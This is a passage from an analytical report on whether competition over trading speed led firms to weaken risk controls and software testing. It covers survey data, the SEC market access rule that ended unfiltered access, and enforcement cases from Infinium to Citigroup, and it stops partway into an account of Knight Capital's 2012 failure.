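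| Control | Firms using it, of 26 |
|---|---|
| Maximum order size | 26 |
| Control to stop a firm trading with itself | 26 |
| Limits on the rate of messages and trades | 25 |
| Cap on repeated automated trades | 25 |
| Exchange's own record of the firm's trades, to compare with the firm's | 25 |
| Price limits or trading pauses | 24 |
| Alerts about volatile markets | 20 |
| Credit limits | 19 |

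All the brokers that responded used limits on order size, price and message rates, and had some way of stopping a customer's orders. FIA described these brokers as a representative sample but did not say how many there were.

Every control in the table works during live trading, and the results include no figures on pre-deployment testing. They don't show how many firms ran simulations, how long a typical test lasted or how often firms launched before finishing one. FIA's own summary describes both surveys as surveys of risk controls. The CFTC had also asked about testing, including what an effective testing regime needs and how to distinguish major software changes from minor ones, but FIA answered these questions with recommendations instead of data.

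FIA opposed classifying software changes as major or minor, and argued that the people responsible for the software should decide how much testing each change needs. There is a sound technical case for this, since a one-line edit can do more damage than a thousand new lines. But it leaves the decision inside the firm, where the pressure to launch is strongest. A developer whose manager wants a strategy live by Monday could follow FIA's advice and still test too little.

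FIA had an interest in good results. It argued in its letter that the futures markets were already well protected, that members had adopted these controls without any rule forcing them to, and that detailed regulation could do harm. The many 25s and 26s in its table support that argument. According to the Chicago Fed's 2014 letter, critics had raised a similar objection to studies of the benefits of high-speed trading, many of which came from trading firms, exchanges that served them, or academics they sponsored. But FIA also published the less impressive figures for credit limits and volatility alerts, along with the firms' reasons for not using them, so its choice of questions is a bigger problem than its honesty.

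The FIA survey's results and the Chicago Fed's finding that most firms skipped some pre-trade checks can both be true, even of the same firm. FIA reported whether a firm used a control at all, while the Chicago Fed's interviewers learned that firms used fewer controls on some strategies than on others. A firm could have a maximum order size on nine strategies, leave it off the tenth to save a few microseconds, and truthfully answer yes to FIA. It could also set the maximum so high that no order would reach it, as market makers did with their limits at one exchange. Some of the difference could also reflect real change, since the studies were about two years apart and Knight collapsed between them.

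### What people are willing and able to report

Firms could admit skipping order checks to reduce latency because the reason sounds respectable. Everyone in the business cares about latency, and a firm can argue that its other controls cover the risk. Admitting that the firm knew a program needed another two weeks of testing and launched it anyway because a rival was close is much more embarrassing. So the absence of any recorded admission of this kind to the Chicago Fed is only weak evidence that firms didn't do this.

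Interviewees may also not know how much testing their firm does. A team can drop one slow test, then run another only before large releases, and two years later test much less than it used to, without anyone having decided to cut testing. A risk manager who sincerely describes the official process could therefore give a misleading picture of what developers do when they are busy.

The sample is probably also skewed, making formal testing look more common than it was. A trading firm that agrees to discuss its controls with a Federal Reserve bank is likely to be fairly proud of them, and a firm that has already gone bankrupt can't be interviewed. But at least one participant, the fifth broker, asked for an interview to criticize direct access to exchanges, which it did not allow.

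A better survey would ask each firm about its last ten software changes instead of its general policy. For each change, the firm would report how large it was, how many days it was tested, who set the launch date, and which planned tests were unfinished on that date. Researchers could then compare firms in crowded markets with firms that had few rivals, and check the answers against the firms' logs. Some of those logs should exist, because FIA recommends that firms record when they made each material change, who made it and what it was, though its list does not include how long they tested it.

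## Unfiltered market access and the rule that ended it

Trading firms told the Chicago Fed that they left out order checks to reduce latency, but outsiders could not confirm this. Unfiltered access is a better test of whether competition leads firms to drop safeguards, because it spread within a few years and a rule then ended it on known dates. Researchers can therefore compare the market before and after the rule.

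### How an order could bypass the broker

Only registered broker-dealers can be members of a US stock exchange, so any other trading firm has to send its orders through one. The broker has an identifier at each exchange and is legally responsible for every order that carries that identifier, as the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains.

In the older arrangement, the customer's program sends an order to the broker's computers, which check that the customer can afford it and that its price and size look sensible, then pass it to the exchange under the broker's identifier. In sponsored access, the customer sends the order straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier, though an outside company's software may check it on the way. If nobody checks the order on the broker's behalf, the access is unfiltered, or "naked", and the broker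 learns of any trade only afterwards.

Lee, in *Land of Sponsored Access*, an article based on research at the Boston consultancy Aite Group, gives typical latencies for the three routes in about 2009:

| Route to the exchange | Typical latency in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Through the broker's systems | 4,000–8,000 |
| Sponsored access with checks, from a co-located server | 550–750 |
| Unfiltered sponsored access | 250–350 |

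Dropping the checks therefore saved a customer with sponsored access between 200 and 500 microseconds. The checks themselves explain only part of this, since Lee puts a typical set at about 125 microseconds and a single check at 5 to 10. But even one check could matter, because the usual winning margin in the London races was about as long as a single check takes.

Unfiltered access could also save customers money, which may have mattered more to some of them than speed. Exchanges gave discounts to members with high trading volumes, so several small firms could pay lower fees by trading under one broker's identifier. Access with checks also cost more, which Lee says favored brokers that offered access without checks.

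Defenders of unfiltered access pointed out that customers usually ran their own checks and that brokers investigated customers before letting them trade. They also thought it was enough for exchanges to monitor orders and send brokers copies of completed trades. Lee adds that ordinary checks can raise false alarms about strategies that post many orders and cancel most of them.

However, the SEC understood that some brokers simply took their customers' word that checks existed. Reports of completed trades could also arrive too late. In the SEC's example, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program will have sent orders worth $720 million. A broker that noticed sooner might still have been unable to respond quickly because, according to the Chicago Fed's 2010 letter, some exchanges gave brokers no automated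 way to stop a customer's trading.

### How common it was

Aite Group's *Land of Sponsored Access* (2009), the report behind Lee's article, gives the best-known estimate. It put unfiltered access at 38% of US share trading, up from 9% in 2005, according to a Reuters story quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *"Naked Access" now 38% of U.S. Trading* (2009). Another Reuters story, carried by elEconomista, reported that filtered and unfiltered sponsored access together made up half of all volume, and that filtered access had grown only slightly in four years. Almost all the growth was therefore in unfiltered access, which bypassed the broker's checks.

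These numbers are rough. Aite combined its own estimates with information from trading venues, brokers, vendors and trading firms, some of which had a commercial interest in the subject. It is also unclear what the 38% measures. Reuters described it as trading by firms with unfiltered access, which could include orders those firms sent by other routes. The SEC, which took the figure from a newspaper's account of the report, described it as the volume that went through unfiltered access.

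Other estimates were lower. Lime Brokerage told the SEC in March 2010 that the share of trading was between 10% and 38%, though it thought the share of orders was much higher. A Nasdaq executive said in early 2009 that sponsored access could account for more than 15% of that exchange's volume. Unfiltered access was probably widespread and growing, but nobody seems to have known its share to within ten percentage points.

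The growth also doesn't show that any particular firm gave up checks it used to have. High-frequency trading grew quickly over the same years, and new firms may have started with unfiltered access. Lime Brokerage (2008) offers some evidence of a change in practice. In this letter to the SEC, Lime's chairman wrote that brokers had historically had to check that a customer could afford an order before it reached the market, and that the SEC had let this safeguard lapse by accepting sponsored access. He admitted that it was unusual for a broker to ask for more regulation, but Lime sold access with checks, so a ban on unfiltered access would hurt its cheaper rivals.

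Lime's complaint also suggests that competition could favor unfiltered access only because the regulator tolerated it. European rules did not allow unfiltered access, according to the Reuters story in elEconomista. Even in the US, most brokers seem to have kept some checks, since the SEC expected only about 5% of the 1,375 brokers covered by its rule to need to build a checking system from scratch. Those few could still have handled a large share of trading if they served the fastest customers.

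### What the rule requires

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, on November 3, 2010. Brokers had to comply with most of it by July 14, 2011. In June 2011, the SEC (2011) extended the deadline to November 30, 2011 for the credit and capital checks for all securities, and for the whole rule for bonds and other fixed-income securities. It wanted to give brokers more time to "develop, test, and implement" their controls.

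Under the rule, a broker's systems must automatically reject an order before it reaches the market if the order:

- would take a customer over its credit limit, or the broker's own trading over its capital limit;
- has a price or size outside set limits, or appears to duplicate an earlier order;
- breaks a regulation that applies before an order enters the market, such as a trading halt, or involves a security that the customer may not trade.

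The credit and capital limits apply to orders sent, not just trades completed, because a fast program can send many orders before the first trades are confirmed. To reduce false alarms, a broker may count an order at less than its full value if a sound model gives the order a low chance of trading. The broker must also restrict its trading systems to authorized people and send its surveillance staff immediate reports of trades.

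These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker can buy the software from an outside company but not from the customer whose orders the software checks, even if the customer's version is better. However, a broker may assign some regulatory checks, by written contract, to a customer that is itself a broker-dealer and knows the end client better, but it can't assign the credit, price and size checks. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, explains in *Market Access* that the rule effectively prohibits unfiltered access because it requires the broker to apply its controls before the trade.

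The broker must review its controls at least once a year. Its chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Some commenters wanted a risk or compliance officer to certify instead, but the SEC insisted on the chief executive and estimated that the work would take that person five hours a year.

The rule covers orders a broker sends for its customers and for itself, and Knight Capital breached it in 2012 while handling customers' orders. But none of the rule's specific checks tests a trading program before it goes live, and the chief executive doesn't certify that anyone has run such a test.

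A legal duty to have checks did not guarantee that the checks were good. *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity* (Bashur and Eckert, 2021) puts the fines paid in the rule's first decade at about $80 million. Bashur and Eckert also complain that brokers had to learn much of what the rule meant from enforcement cases. The rule was still in force in 2025, when the SEC applied to extend its approval to collect information under the rule.

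### What the SEC and commenters said about competition

The SEC knew of brokers that refused to offer unfiltered access because of the risk. It warned that without a rule they "could be compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it. This was a prediction, and the SEC named no broker that had given in. But a broker described the same pressure to the Chicago Fed, saying it had lost customers to rivals with looser checks.

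Nearly all of the 47 comment letters supported the rule's overall aim, even though any broker that wanted checks could already have used them. The prisoner's dilemma explains this well, because a broker that adds checks loses its fastest customers only if other brokers don't add them too. The broker Wedbush Securities argued in its letter that applying certain checks to all orders would remove the difference in speed and so encourage firms to use them. Some supporters, like Lime, already sold access with checks and may also have backed the rule to get rid of cheaper competition.

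One critic wrote that requiring a risk system independent of the customer "could destroy the business model" of some brokers and options traders. Another said the extra latency would make some small trading firms' algorithms useless. Firms facing a new rule tend to exaggerate the harm it will do, but these complaints at least show that latency was a serious objection to the checks.

There was also some doubt about whether the rule would make competition fairer. Markets Media's *Market Access Rule Debated* reported that the head of one automated trading firm warned that brokers would trade fast while their customers traded slowly. The SEC accepted that the rule would slow orders and might drive out some smaller firms, but judged the added safety worth it.

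### What changed when the checks became compulsory

Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, examined the last stage of the rule, which made credit and capital checks compulsory on November 30, 2011. They concluded that the checks added latency and pushed some strategies that depended on speed out of the market.

The study covers 120 US stocks (40 large, 40 medium and 40 small) over four months around that date. Its regressions estimate what changed afterward, controlling for each stock's usual level, the general trend, and daily changes in price, volatility and trading activity. The full results are in its internet appendix.

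Very fast trades became less common. The researchers measured how long it took for someone to trade against a new best price on Nasdaq. The share of trades in the band ending at 200 microseconds fell by 2.1 percentage points, while the share that took more than 900 microseconds rose by 2.5 points. If the checks had only delayed the same trades by the 125 microseconds Lee estimated, the shares in the bands ending at 300 and 400 microseconds should have risen, but they fell slightly. This fits the conclusion that some fast traders left, although a much longer delay could produce the same pattern.

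Market makers benefited from the rule. After a trade on another exchange, they have to update their Nasdaq quotes before a faster trader snipes them. The share of updates and cancellations that came within about three milliseconds rose by 1.1 percentage points. The rule probably hindered snipers more than market makers because it requires checks on new orders but not on cancellations.

The average price move against market makers in the fifteen seconds after a trade also shrank by 0.007% of the share price, or about 70 cents on a $10,000 trade. Market makers passed the whole saving on to the investors who traded with them, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues.

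The biggest threat to these results is that something else changed at the same time. The end of the year is an unusual period for trading, so the researchers repeated the analysis around November 30, 2012, when no new checks began, and found no significant effect. But on November 30, 2011, six central banks jointly made it cheaper for foreign banks to borrow dollars during the European debt crisis, and share prices jumped. The regressions allow for volatility, which should remove some of the effect of this news but perhaps not all.

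Canadian stocks are a useful comparison because they were exposed to the same news but not to the SEC's rule. The researchers matched US stocks to stocks that traded only in Canada, and found that quoting and trading fell in the US relative to Canada while trading costs improved. They found good matches only for the 80 medium and small US stocks, so the results for large stocks have no such comparison. They also had only daily Canadian data, so they used a cruder measure of trading costs.

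The study also captures only part of the rule's effect. Brokers had to check prices and sizes from July 2011, so many orders had probably slowed before the study period began. Some brokers may have introduced the credit checks before the November deadline. Both would make the estimated change smaller than the full effect of ending unfiltered access. The regressions also compare stocks rather than traders, so they don't directly show that the customers who lost unfiltered access were the ones who slowed down or left.

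Even so, this is fairly good evidence that the checks put fast traders at a real disadvantage. Together with the growth of unfiltered access and the broker's lost customers, it makes a strong case that competition over latency weakened a safeguard. It doesn't show how many failures the rule prevented, because cheaper trading is a sign of less sniping, not of fewer runaway programs.

### From order checks to testing

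Unfiltered access was a gap in live controls, so it is only indirect evidence about pre-deployment testing. It does show that some brokers and trading firms accepted a greater risk of a costly failure in order to gain an advantage over rivals. Others bore part of that risk, as they do when a firm cuts testing, so the same incentive could lead firms to shorten their tests.

But order checks put a firm at a disadvantage in every race, while testing only delays its launch. Competition between brokers also helped unfiltered access spread, because customers could choose a broker with fewer checks. Proprietary trading firms have no customers who could leave for a firm with shorter tests.

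Competition over latency also rewards brokers for making checks faster. On the day the SEC adopted the rule, Lime Brokerage (2010) advertised a full set of checks that added less than 10 microseconds, compared with Lee's industry average of 125 microseconds. This is a seller's claim, but if it is roughly right, much of the conflict between speed and safety was an engineering problem. Firms can also automate their tests, but they can't speed up a live pilot that has to wait for a trading halt.

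Weaker live controls can be a reason to test more, because a fault that reaches the market is likely to cost more. In the toy model with fast rivals, doubling the loss from such a fault roughly doubles the best testing time, provided the firm pays the whole loss. So a firm that had tested carefully because it had no other protection could have tested less once the rule made its broker check every order.

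## Enforcement records: which failures followed skipped tests

After a failure, a regulator or exchange can demand a firm's logs and emails, so enforcement cases sometimes show how much testing a particular program had before it went live. Most of the cases below come from the SEC and CME Group, which runs several large US futures exchanges and disciplines the firms that trade on them.

Four questions determine how much a case can tell us about competition and testing:

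- Did the firm have a testing procedure? A firm with none had nothing to skip, and may never have tested well.
- Did it follow the procedure before this launch?
- Did the gap in testing cause the failure? A fault can also get past a complete set of tests.
- Did investigators announce a commercial reason for the gap, such as a rival's launch?

To support the claim that competition reduced testing, a case must involve a firm that had a testing procedure, ignored it because a rival was close, and failed as a result. None of these cases meets all three conditions, but that of Infinium Capital Management, a proprietary trading firm in Chicago, comes fairly close.

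### Infinium's new algorithm

Infinium's three-phase protocol for testing new algorithms included trading in a simulated environment and six to eight weeks of back-testing, according to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011). On February 3, 2010, Infinium ran an algorithm that it had finished the night before and back-tested for one to two hours.

The algorithm traded on the relationship between crude oil futures and the United States Oil Fund, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that tracks the oil price and trades like a stock. Reuters obtained letters from Infinium's lawyer and a developer's notes. *Infinium Capital´s odyssey into HFT Oil ETF/Oil Futures arbitrage* (ASusilovic, 2010), a forum post, reproduces an FT Alphaville article that quotes the Reuters report. Infinium switched the program on less than four minutes before the exchange set the day's official oil price. In about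 three seconds, it sent 6,767 orders to buy one futures contract each.

Within 24 seconds Infinium had bought 4,612 contracts. Each covers 1,000 barrels, so the firm held contracts for roughly $355 million of oil. The volume of orders had also jammed the firm's order router. The remaining 2,155 orders never traded. Infinium sold the position within minutes, mostly through large block trades, and lost $1.03 million.

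Two automatic limits should have stopped the program. One capped the size of a single order, but every order was for one contract, so none came near the cap. The other capped the total number of contracts that a strategy could buy or sell in one product. Infinium had set this cap for the fund, because the strategy was supposed to trade the fund against crude. Someone had configured the strategy the wrong way round, so it traded crude against the fund, and the cap was far too high for crude. To use invented numbers, a cap of 10,000 units would stop a program after it had bought $400,000 of a fund at $40 a share, but would allow it to buy about $770 million of crude futures.

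CME Group also disciplined the employee who had developed the strategy, in a separate *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011). He was relying on a third safeguard, which should have halted trading once Infinium made ten or more trades in a second. It didn't work, and the program averaged nearly 200 trades a second. He was not responsible for maintaining the safeguard. CME Group fined him $50,000 and suspended his trading privileges for 25 business days.

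The missing weeks of back-testing are less clearly a cause of the failure, because the error was in a configuration file and a back-test run with different settings would have missed it however long it lasted. Simulation was more likely to have caught it. If Infinium had run the program in a simulator with the same file, the testers would probably have noticed thousands of crude oil orders in three seconds.

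The employee's notice describes him as "live-testing" the strategy, so he was apparently using the real market for work that the protocol assigned to a simulator. According to the notice, the ten-trades-a-second safeguard had worked many times before. If this means that it had stopped many live programs, Infinium's developers may have been in the habit of testing in the market and relying on the safeguard to catch their mistakes. The launch on February 3 would then have been fairly ordinary for the firm, and explaining it would not require a special reason to hurry that day.

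### Why Infinium skipped its own protocol

CME Group didn't say in either notice why the program was live after an hour or two of tests, and the press accounts don't give a reason either. Infinium's chief executive blamed "human error in a software test group", according to Finextra's *HFT firm's faulty algo blamed for oil price surge*, but that only identifies who he thought made the mistake. CME compliance officials also interviewed engineers and developers who had quit or lost their jobs after the failure, according to Cayman Compass' *Oil trading mayhem investigation*. These former employees might have known the reason, but nothing they said about it seems to have become public.

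Computerworld's *Rushed software testing results in unprecedented fine for futures giant Infinium* gives no sign of a deadline or a rival. "Rushed" seems to be the reporter's description of how short the tests were, not evidence of time pressure.

The only hint of competition comes from FT Alphaville, which suggested that Infinium might be new to trading oil funds against oil futures and named two more experienced firms. A newcomer could have hurried to catch up, or it could have reasoned that a few more weeks would make little difference when others were already so far ahead. Or the developer may just have been impatient to see his own program work.

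Skipping the tests could have looked profitable even without a close rival. Infinium's trading loss and its $350,000 fine for this failure totaled about $1.4 million. If skipping six weeks of tests raised the chance of such a failure by 20 percentage points (an invented figure), the expected cost would be about $280,000, or a little over $9,000 for each trading day gained. Infinium had a financial reason to launch early if it expected the strategy to earn more than that a day and ignored the chance of a much larger loss on a $355 million position.

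### The fault that Infinium already knew about

Infinium had lost control of another program the previous autumn. On October 7, 2009, an automated system sent mistaken orders. Managers told traders verbally not to use the faulty function and planned to fix it during an overhaul of all the firm's trading software. According to the *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011) on these events, they did nothing more, and the function failed again on October 28.

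This time the failure began with an order to sell 136 futures contracts on the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on Nasdaq. The program kept increasing the quantity and cutting the price to match the highest bid, so each change produced an immediate sale. The order grew to 1,086 contracts. Dozens more orders followed, and many changed in the same way. In seven seconds Infinium sold 6,958 contracts while its selling price fell by about 1.6%. The exchange later adjusted the price of 763 of those contracts.

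Infinium had already known about the fault for three weeks, so more testing wouldn't have told it anything important. It relied on a verbal instruction when it needed to remove or disable the code. CME Group fined it $500,000 for the October failures, more than its fine for the untested oil algorithm. The fines totaled $850,000, according to International Business Times' *High-Frequency Trading Firm Fined for Three Separate Malfunctions*.

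### Untested code at Direct Edge

On November 8, 2010, two stock exchanges owned by Direct Edge deployed untested code changes. According to the SEC (2011), the exchanges then executed more shares than three of their members had ordered. The unwanted trades involved about 27 million shares in 1,000 stocks and were worth roughly $773 million.

Direct Edge told the members to sell the extra shares and claim back any losses. One did, and claimed $105,000. The others refused, so the exchanges took over the shares, which their own rules did not allow. The cleanup cost them about $2.1 million, less than 0.3% of the value of the trades, but it could have cost much more in a falling market.

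The link between missing tests and failure is clearer at Direct Edge than at Infinium, because the SEC attributed the excess trades to the untested code. But the SEC's announcement doesn't establish whether Direct Edge had a procedure that required tests. The remedial plan included better policies for developing and maintaining systems, which suggests the old ones were weak. In Mondo Visione's *Direct Edge Statement Regarding SEC Proceeding* (2011), Direct Edge said it had a plan to meet its obligations in a "sustainable, repeatable and demonstrable way".

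Direct Edge was competing with other exchanges for orders and may have felt pressure to put changes live quickly, though the SEC did not say so. A second failure, in April 2011, also suggests that haste does not explain everything, because it was an operating mistake that involved no new product. A database administrator accidentally disabled connections at one of its exchanges, and members claimed more than $668,000 in losses.

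### Two public offerings on untried ground

Competition for listings seems a more likely reason for exchanges to hurry, because a company usually picks one exchange for its shares. BATS had grown by attracting trading in companies listed elsewhere, and it wanted listings too. In March 2012 it tried to list its own shares on its own exchange, but a software fault disrupted the start of trading and BATS withdrew the offering. The wish to win listings explains why BATS was launching a listing service, but it doesn't show that BATS tested the software for less time than it otherwise would have. No regulator appears to have published findings on that question.

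The record is much more detailed for Nasdaq's failure two months later, when Facebook first sold shares to the public. Nasdaq opened trading in new shares with an auction called the cross. Its software took one or two milliseconds to find the price at which the most shares would trade. It then checked for orders canceled in the meantime and recalculated the price if it found any.

Each new calculation accounted for only one more cancellation, according to the SEC order that Courthouse News quotes. If three investors canceled during the first calculation and nobody canceled afterward, the software would need three more calculations to finish, but it would never finish if someone canceled during every calculation. Each calculation also included new orders only up to the next cancellation, so the software could fall further behind.

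Before Facebook's IPO on May 18, 2012, Nasdaq had tested its opening auction system with 40,000 orders, but that day it received more than 496,000. When the auction stalled, managers held an emergency call, removed a few lines of code and let trading start without understanding the root cause, according to the SEC (2013). The auction calculation was by then 19 minutes behind, so it left out more than 38,000 orders that should have been included. About 30,000 of them stayed stuck for over two hours. Nasdaq paid a $10 million penalty, the largest against an exchange at the time.

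A test with 500,000 orders would have been more realistic, but might still have missed the fault. The loop depended on cancellations arriving within the same few milliseconds, so the testers would also have had to simulate many investors cancelling at once. They seem to have failed to anticipate these conditions rather than tried to save time, since generating 500,000 artificial orders instead of 40,000 probably wouldn't have added weeks of delay.

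Nasdaq had also already won the listing. Facebook announced its choice of exchange in April, according to NYU SEED's *The NASDAQ Stock Market, LLC*, a record of the enforcement case. From then on, Nasdaq was working toward a public date that would have been embarrassing to miss, perhaps partly because other companies choosing an exchange were watching. This could help explain the hasty emergency fix. The SEC criticized the haste but didn't attribute it to competition with other exchanges.

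### Faults that testing missed or could not fix

Blue Fire Capital, another trading firm, did test its system before using it. But on January 13, 2010, the system entered orders to buy about 290,000 S&P 500 index contracts and sell about 200,000, all within two seconds. Blue Fire traded with itself in 94% of the resulting volume. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2012) says the system lacked controls such as limits on the rate of orders and trades. Managers didn't know whether the program included certain pre-trade controls.

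The program sent about 1,600 more orders, but the exchange rejected them because each exceeded its limit of 2,000 contracts, and the rejections made the program shut itself down. If the earlier orders had traded in full, Blue Fire could have faced a demand for collateral worth several times its assets, and its clearing firm was at risk too. CME Group fined Blue Fire $150,000. The notice doesn't describe the tests, so they could have been thorough or almost useless.

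Goldman Sachs's failure on August 20, 2013, combined a configuration error with poor live controls. A Goldman system compared customers' options orders with the firm's own indications of interest. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* explains that these indications were supposed to stay inside the system unless they matched a customer's order. The error turned them into real orders priced at $1 and sent about 16,000 of them to exchanges.

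Goldman switched to the new system without telling Mission Control, the unit that monitored its options trading, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015). When automatic blocks stopped the orders the next morning, a Mission Control employee repeatedly lifted the blocks. Goldman could have lost $500 million, but exchanges canceled or repriced many trades, and it lost about $38 million.

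Price checks that were too loose before the market opened also let the orders through. The SEC (2015) found that Goldman's procedure for software changes omitted several precautions that would probably have prevented the failure. Because the procedure didn't require those steps, their omission isn't evidence that anyone skipped a required test. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty.

At Citigroup, the immediate cause was a trader's typing error. On May 2, 2022, a London trader wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed that value into the field for the number of units, which created an order for $444 billion. The system showed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 lines visible, and the trader overrode all those that could be overridden. Other controls blocked most of the order, but an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the rest about 14 minutes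 later, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). A European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

A limit on the total value of a basket of shares would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million for weak controls and poor monitoring.

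The Prudential Regulation Authority supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms in the UK. Its *Final Notice* (2024) also criticizes Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time without following an order through all of them. In May 2018, a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The algorithmic system didn't check the exchange's limit on order size, and the exchange rejected both orders. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it and sent part of it again, so Citigroup bought 2 million shares without the matching sale and lost $2.7 million. Following a large test order from entry to exchange could have exposed the problem.

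The regulator fined Citigroup a further £33.9 million. The regulator had complained repeatedly about the firm's trading controls since 2018, and Citigroup's internal auditors had also found weaknesses. Citigroup fixed most of the problems its auditors identified before the end of May 2022. This history suggests that Citigroup was slow to improve old systems rather than too early in launching a new one.

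### Smaller cases and a comparison

CME Group has also punished smaller firms for poor testing. Marquette Trading's policy required tests before deployment, but the firm deployed one trading system without testing or simulating it, according to FX News Group's *CME fines Marquette Trading for deploying untested ATS*. When staff canceled some of the system's orders by hand, the system entered them again. Marquette paid a $35,000 fine, which is less than four days' earnings for a strategy that makes $10,000 a day. Another firm paid $135,000 after letting its traders use an untested function for requesting quotes, according to National Law Review.

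Aventis Asset Management upgraded its trading program in March 2011 and accidentally removed a control that limited the program to one order every ten minutes. Nothing went wrong until August 12, when the program made more than 13,000 trades in ten minutes, starting at 3:20 a.m., when nobody was at work. The monitoring system reported some of the problems by silent email. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2012) on Aventis attributes the failure to insufficient testing after the upgrade. Rerunning an old test of the order limit would probably have caught the error.

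The table compares the main cases, and includes Knight Capital, which the SEC charged partly with inadequate procedures for deploying and testing code.

| Case | Testing procedure? | Followed? | Did the testing gap cause the failure? | Commercial reason announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinium, October 2009 | Not stated | Not stated | No, the firm knew of the fault | None |
| Blue Fire, January 2010 | Not stated, but it tested | Not stated | Unclear, controls were missing | None |
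| Infinium, February 2010 | Yes | No | Probably | None |
| Direct Edge, November 2010 | Not stated | Code was untested | Yes | None |
| Aventis, August 2011 | Not stated | Not stated, too little testing | Probably | None |
| Nasdaq, May 2012 | Not stated, but it tested | Not stated, too few test orders | Probably | None |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Inadequate | Not stated | In part | None in the charges |
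| Goldman Sachs, August 2013 | Yes, but it lacked precautions | Not stated | Probably, with weak live controls | None |
| Citigroup, May 2022 | Tested systems separately | Not stated | Not the main cause | None in the summaries |
| Marquette, date not given | Yes | No | Probably | None reported |

Infinium's oil algorithm and Marquette's system are the most informative cases because each firm had set its own standard before anything went wrong. The finding against Aventis is weaker because CME Group judged its testing insufficient for failing to reveal the coding error. By that standard, every test that misses a serious fault is insufficient, and after a failure an investigator can nearly always think of a test that would have caught it.

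More recent cases haven't filled the gap. In January 2026, a CME panel found that Tanius Technology had placed several maximum-size orders at once to get a larger share of trades, according to FX News Group's *CME Group imposes $150k fine on prop trading firm Tanius Technology*. The strategy was deliberate, so the case wasn't about inadequate testing.

Two other cases are closer to software failures. Hertshten Group paid $95,000 over messages that looped before the market opened (Finance Magnates, *Looping Messages Trigger CBOT Fine for Proprietary Trading Firm Hertshten Group*). WH Trading paid $30,000 after its algorithm reacted to its own quotes and kept pushing prices apart (FX News Group, *WH Trading to pay $30k fine for alleged CME rule violations*). A simulator that responded to the algorithm's quotes might have caught this, but the reported charge concerned supervision of the live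 program, not how long the firm had tested it.

### Why these cases are a skewed sample

A firm that skips its tests and has no failure rarely attracts an investigation, so enforcement cases cannot show how common or how dangerous skipping is.

An investigator who sees only failures can't tell how often firms skip tests or whether skipping them makes failure more likely. Suppose firms launch 1,000 programs and skip tests on 100 of them. If 9% of the untested programs fail and 1% of the tested ones do, there are 9 failures in each group. Now suppose firms skip tests on 500 programs and the tests are useless, so 1.8% of programs fail either way. There are again 9 failures in each group. In both cases, the investigator sees 18 failures, half of which followed skipped tests.

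The sample also overrepresents failures visible to the whole market, such as runaway orders. Live controls can often stop these, so the sample probably overstates the importance of weak controls relative to weak testing.

Settlements narrow the findings further. In the US cases, the firms generally neither admitted nor denied what the regulator found. A firm worried about lawsuits also has a strong reason to negotiate for less damaging wording. The two UK notices on Citigroup show how much the choice of findings can matter. A reader of the FCA's summary alone would conclude that testing played no part, but the Prudential Regulation Authority listed it among the serious failings.

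Regulators also had little need to establish motive. Under CME Group's rules, it was enough that Infinium had failed to supervise its staff and systems diligently. The SEC's market access rule required Goldman to have adequate controls, whatever its reason for lacking them. An investigator who found an email about beating a rival might have mentioned it to show how serious the case was, but had no obligation to look for one. So the column of "None" in the table is only slight evidence against a commercial motive, especially since most of the CME notices are about a page long.

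### What a comparison group would require

To learn whether skipped tests lead to failures, researchers would have to examine successful launches too. For each failure, they could choose ten successful launches by similar firms in the same year, matched by the size and risk of the software change, and check the logs of both groups for unfinished planned tests. Skipping tests would look dangerous if 60% of failed launches had unfinished tests but only 10% of successful ones did. If the figure was 60% in both groups, skipping tests would look like a common habit that had little to do with the failures.

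That comparison still wouldn't show whether competition caused firms to skip tests. To find out, researchers would have to compare launches in more and less competitive markets, choosing them without regard to whether they failed.

Trading firms are unlikely to volunteer such records, but a regulator could demand them from a random sample of firms. Even one firm's records would help. For example, CME Group's investigators could have listed every algorithm Infinium launched in the year before February 2010 and how many days it tested each one. If most had gone through the full six to eight weeks of testing, something about the oil strategy, perhaps that other firms were already trading it, made this launch different. If most had gone live after an hour or two, Infinium rarely followed its own testing protocol.

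## The Knight Capital failure of August 2012

Knight Capital's failure looks like a clear case of a firm rushing its software to keep up with a rival, because it happened on the first morning of a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) program meant to win back business from firms like Knight. The SEC published far more detail about the failure than CME Group did about Infinium's, so we can ask which of Knight's mistakes a deadline could have caused.

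Knight was a broker-dealer in Jersey City that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. It paid retail brokers to send it their customers' orders and used fast algorithms to profit from those orders, according to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012).

### How the failure happened

The fault was in Knight's order router, SMARS, according to the SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. If a customer wants to buy 500 shares, SMARS receives this "parent" order and sends smaller "child" orders, of perhaps 100 shares each, to exchanges and other venues. A counter adds up the shares bought so far, and the router stops sending child orders when the total reaches 500.

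Knight had a function called Power Peg that worked this way. It stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. Power Peg could then no longer detect when it had filled an order. Nobody discovered this, because Knight did not retest a function it had stopped using.

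In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part in the NYSE's program. Orders for the program would carry a flag, a marker that determines which code the router runs. Knight reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg, which was safe only if the new code had replaced the old on every server.

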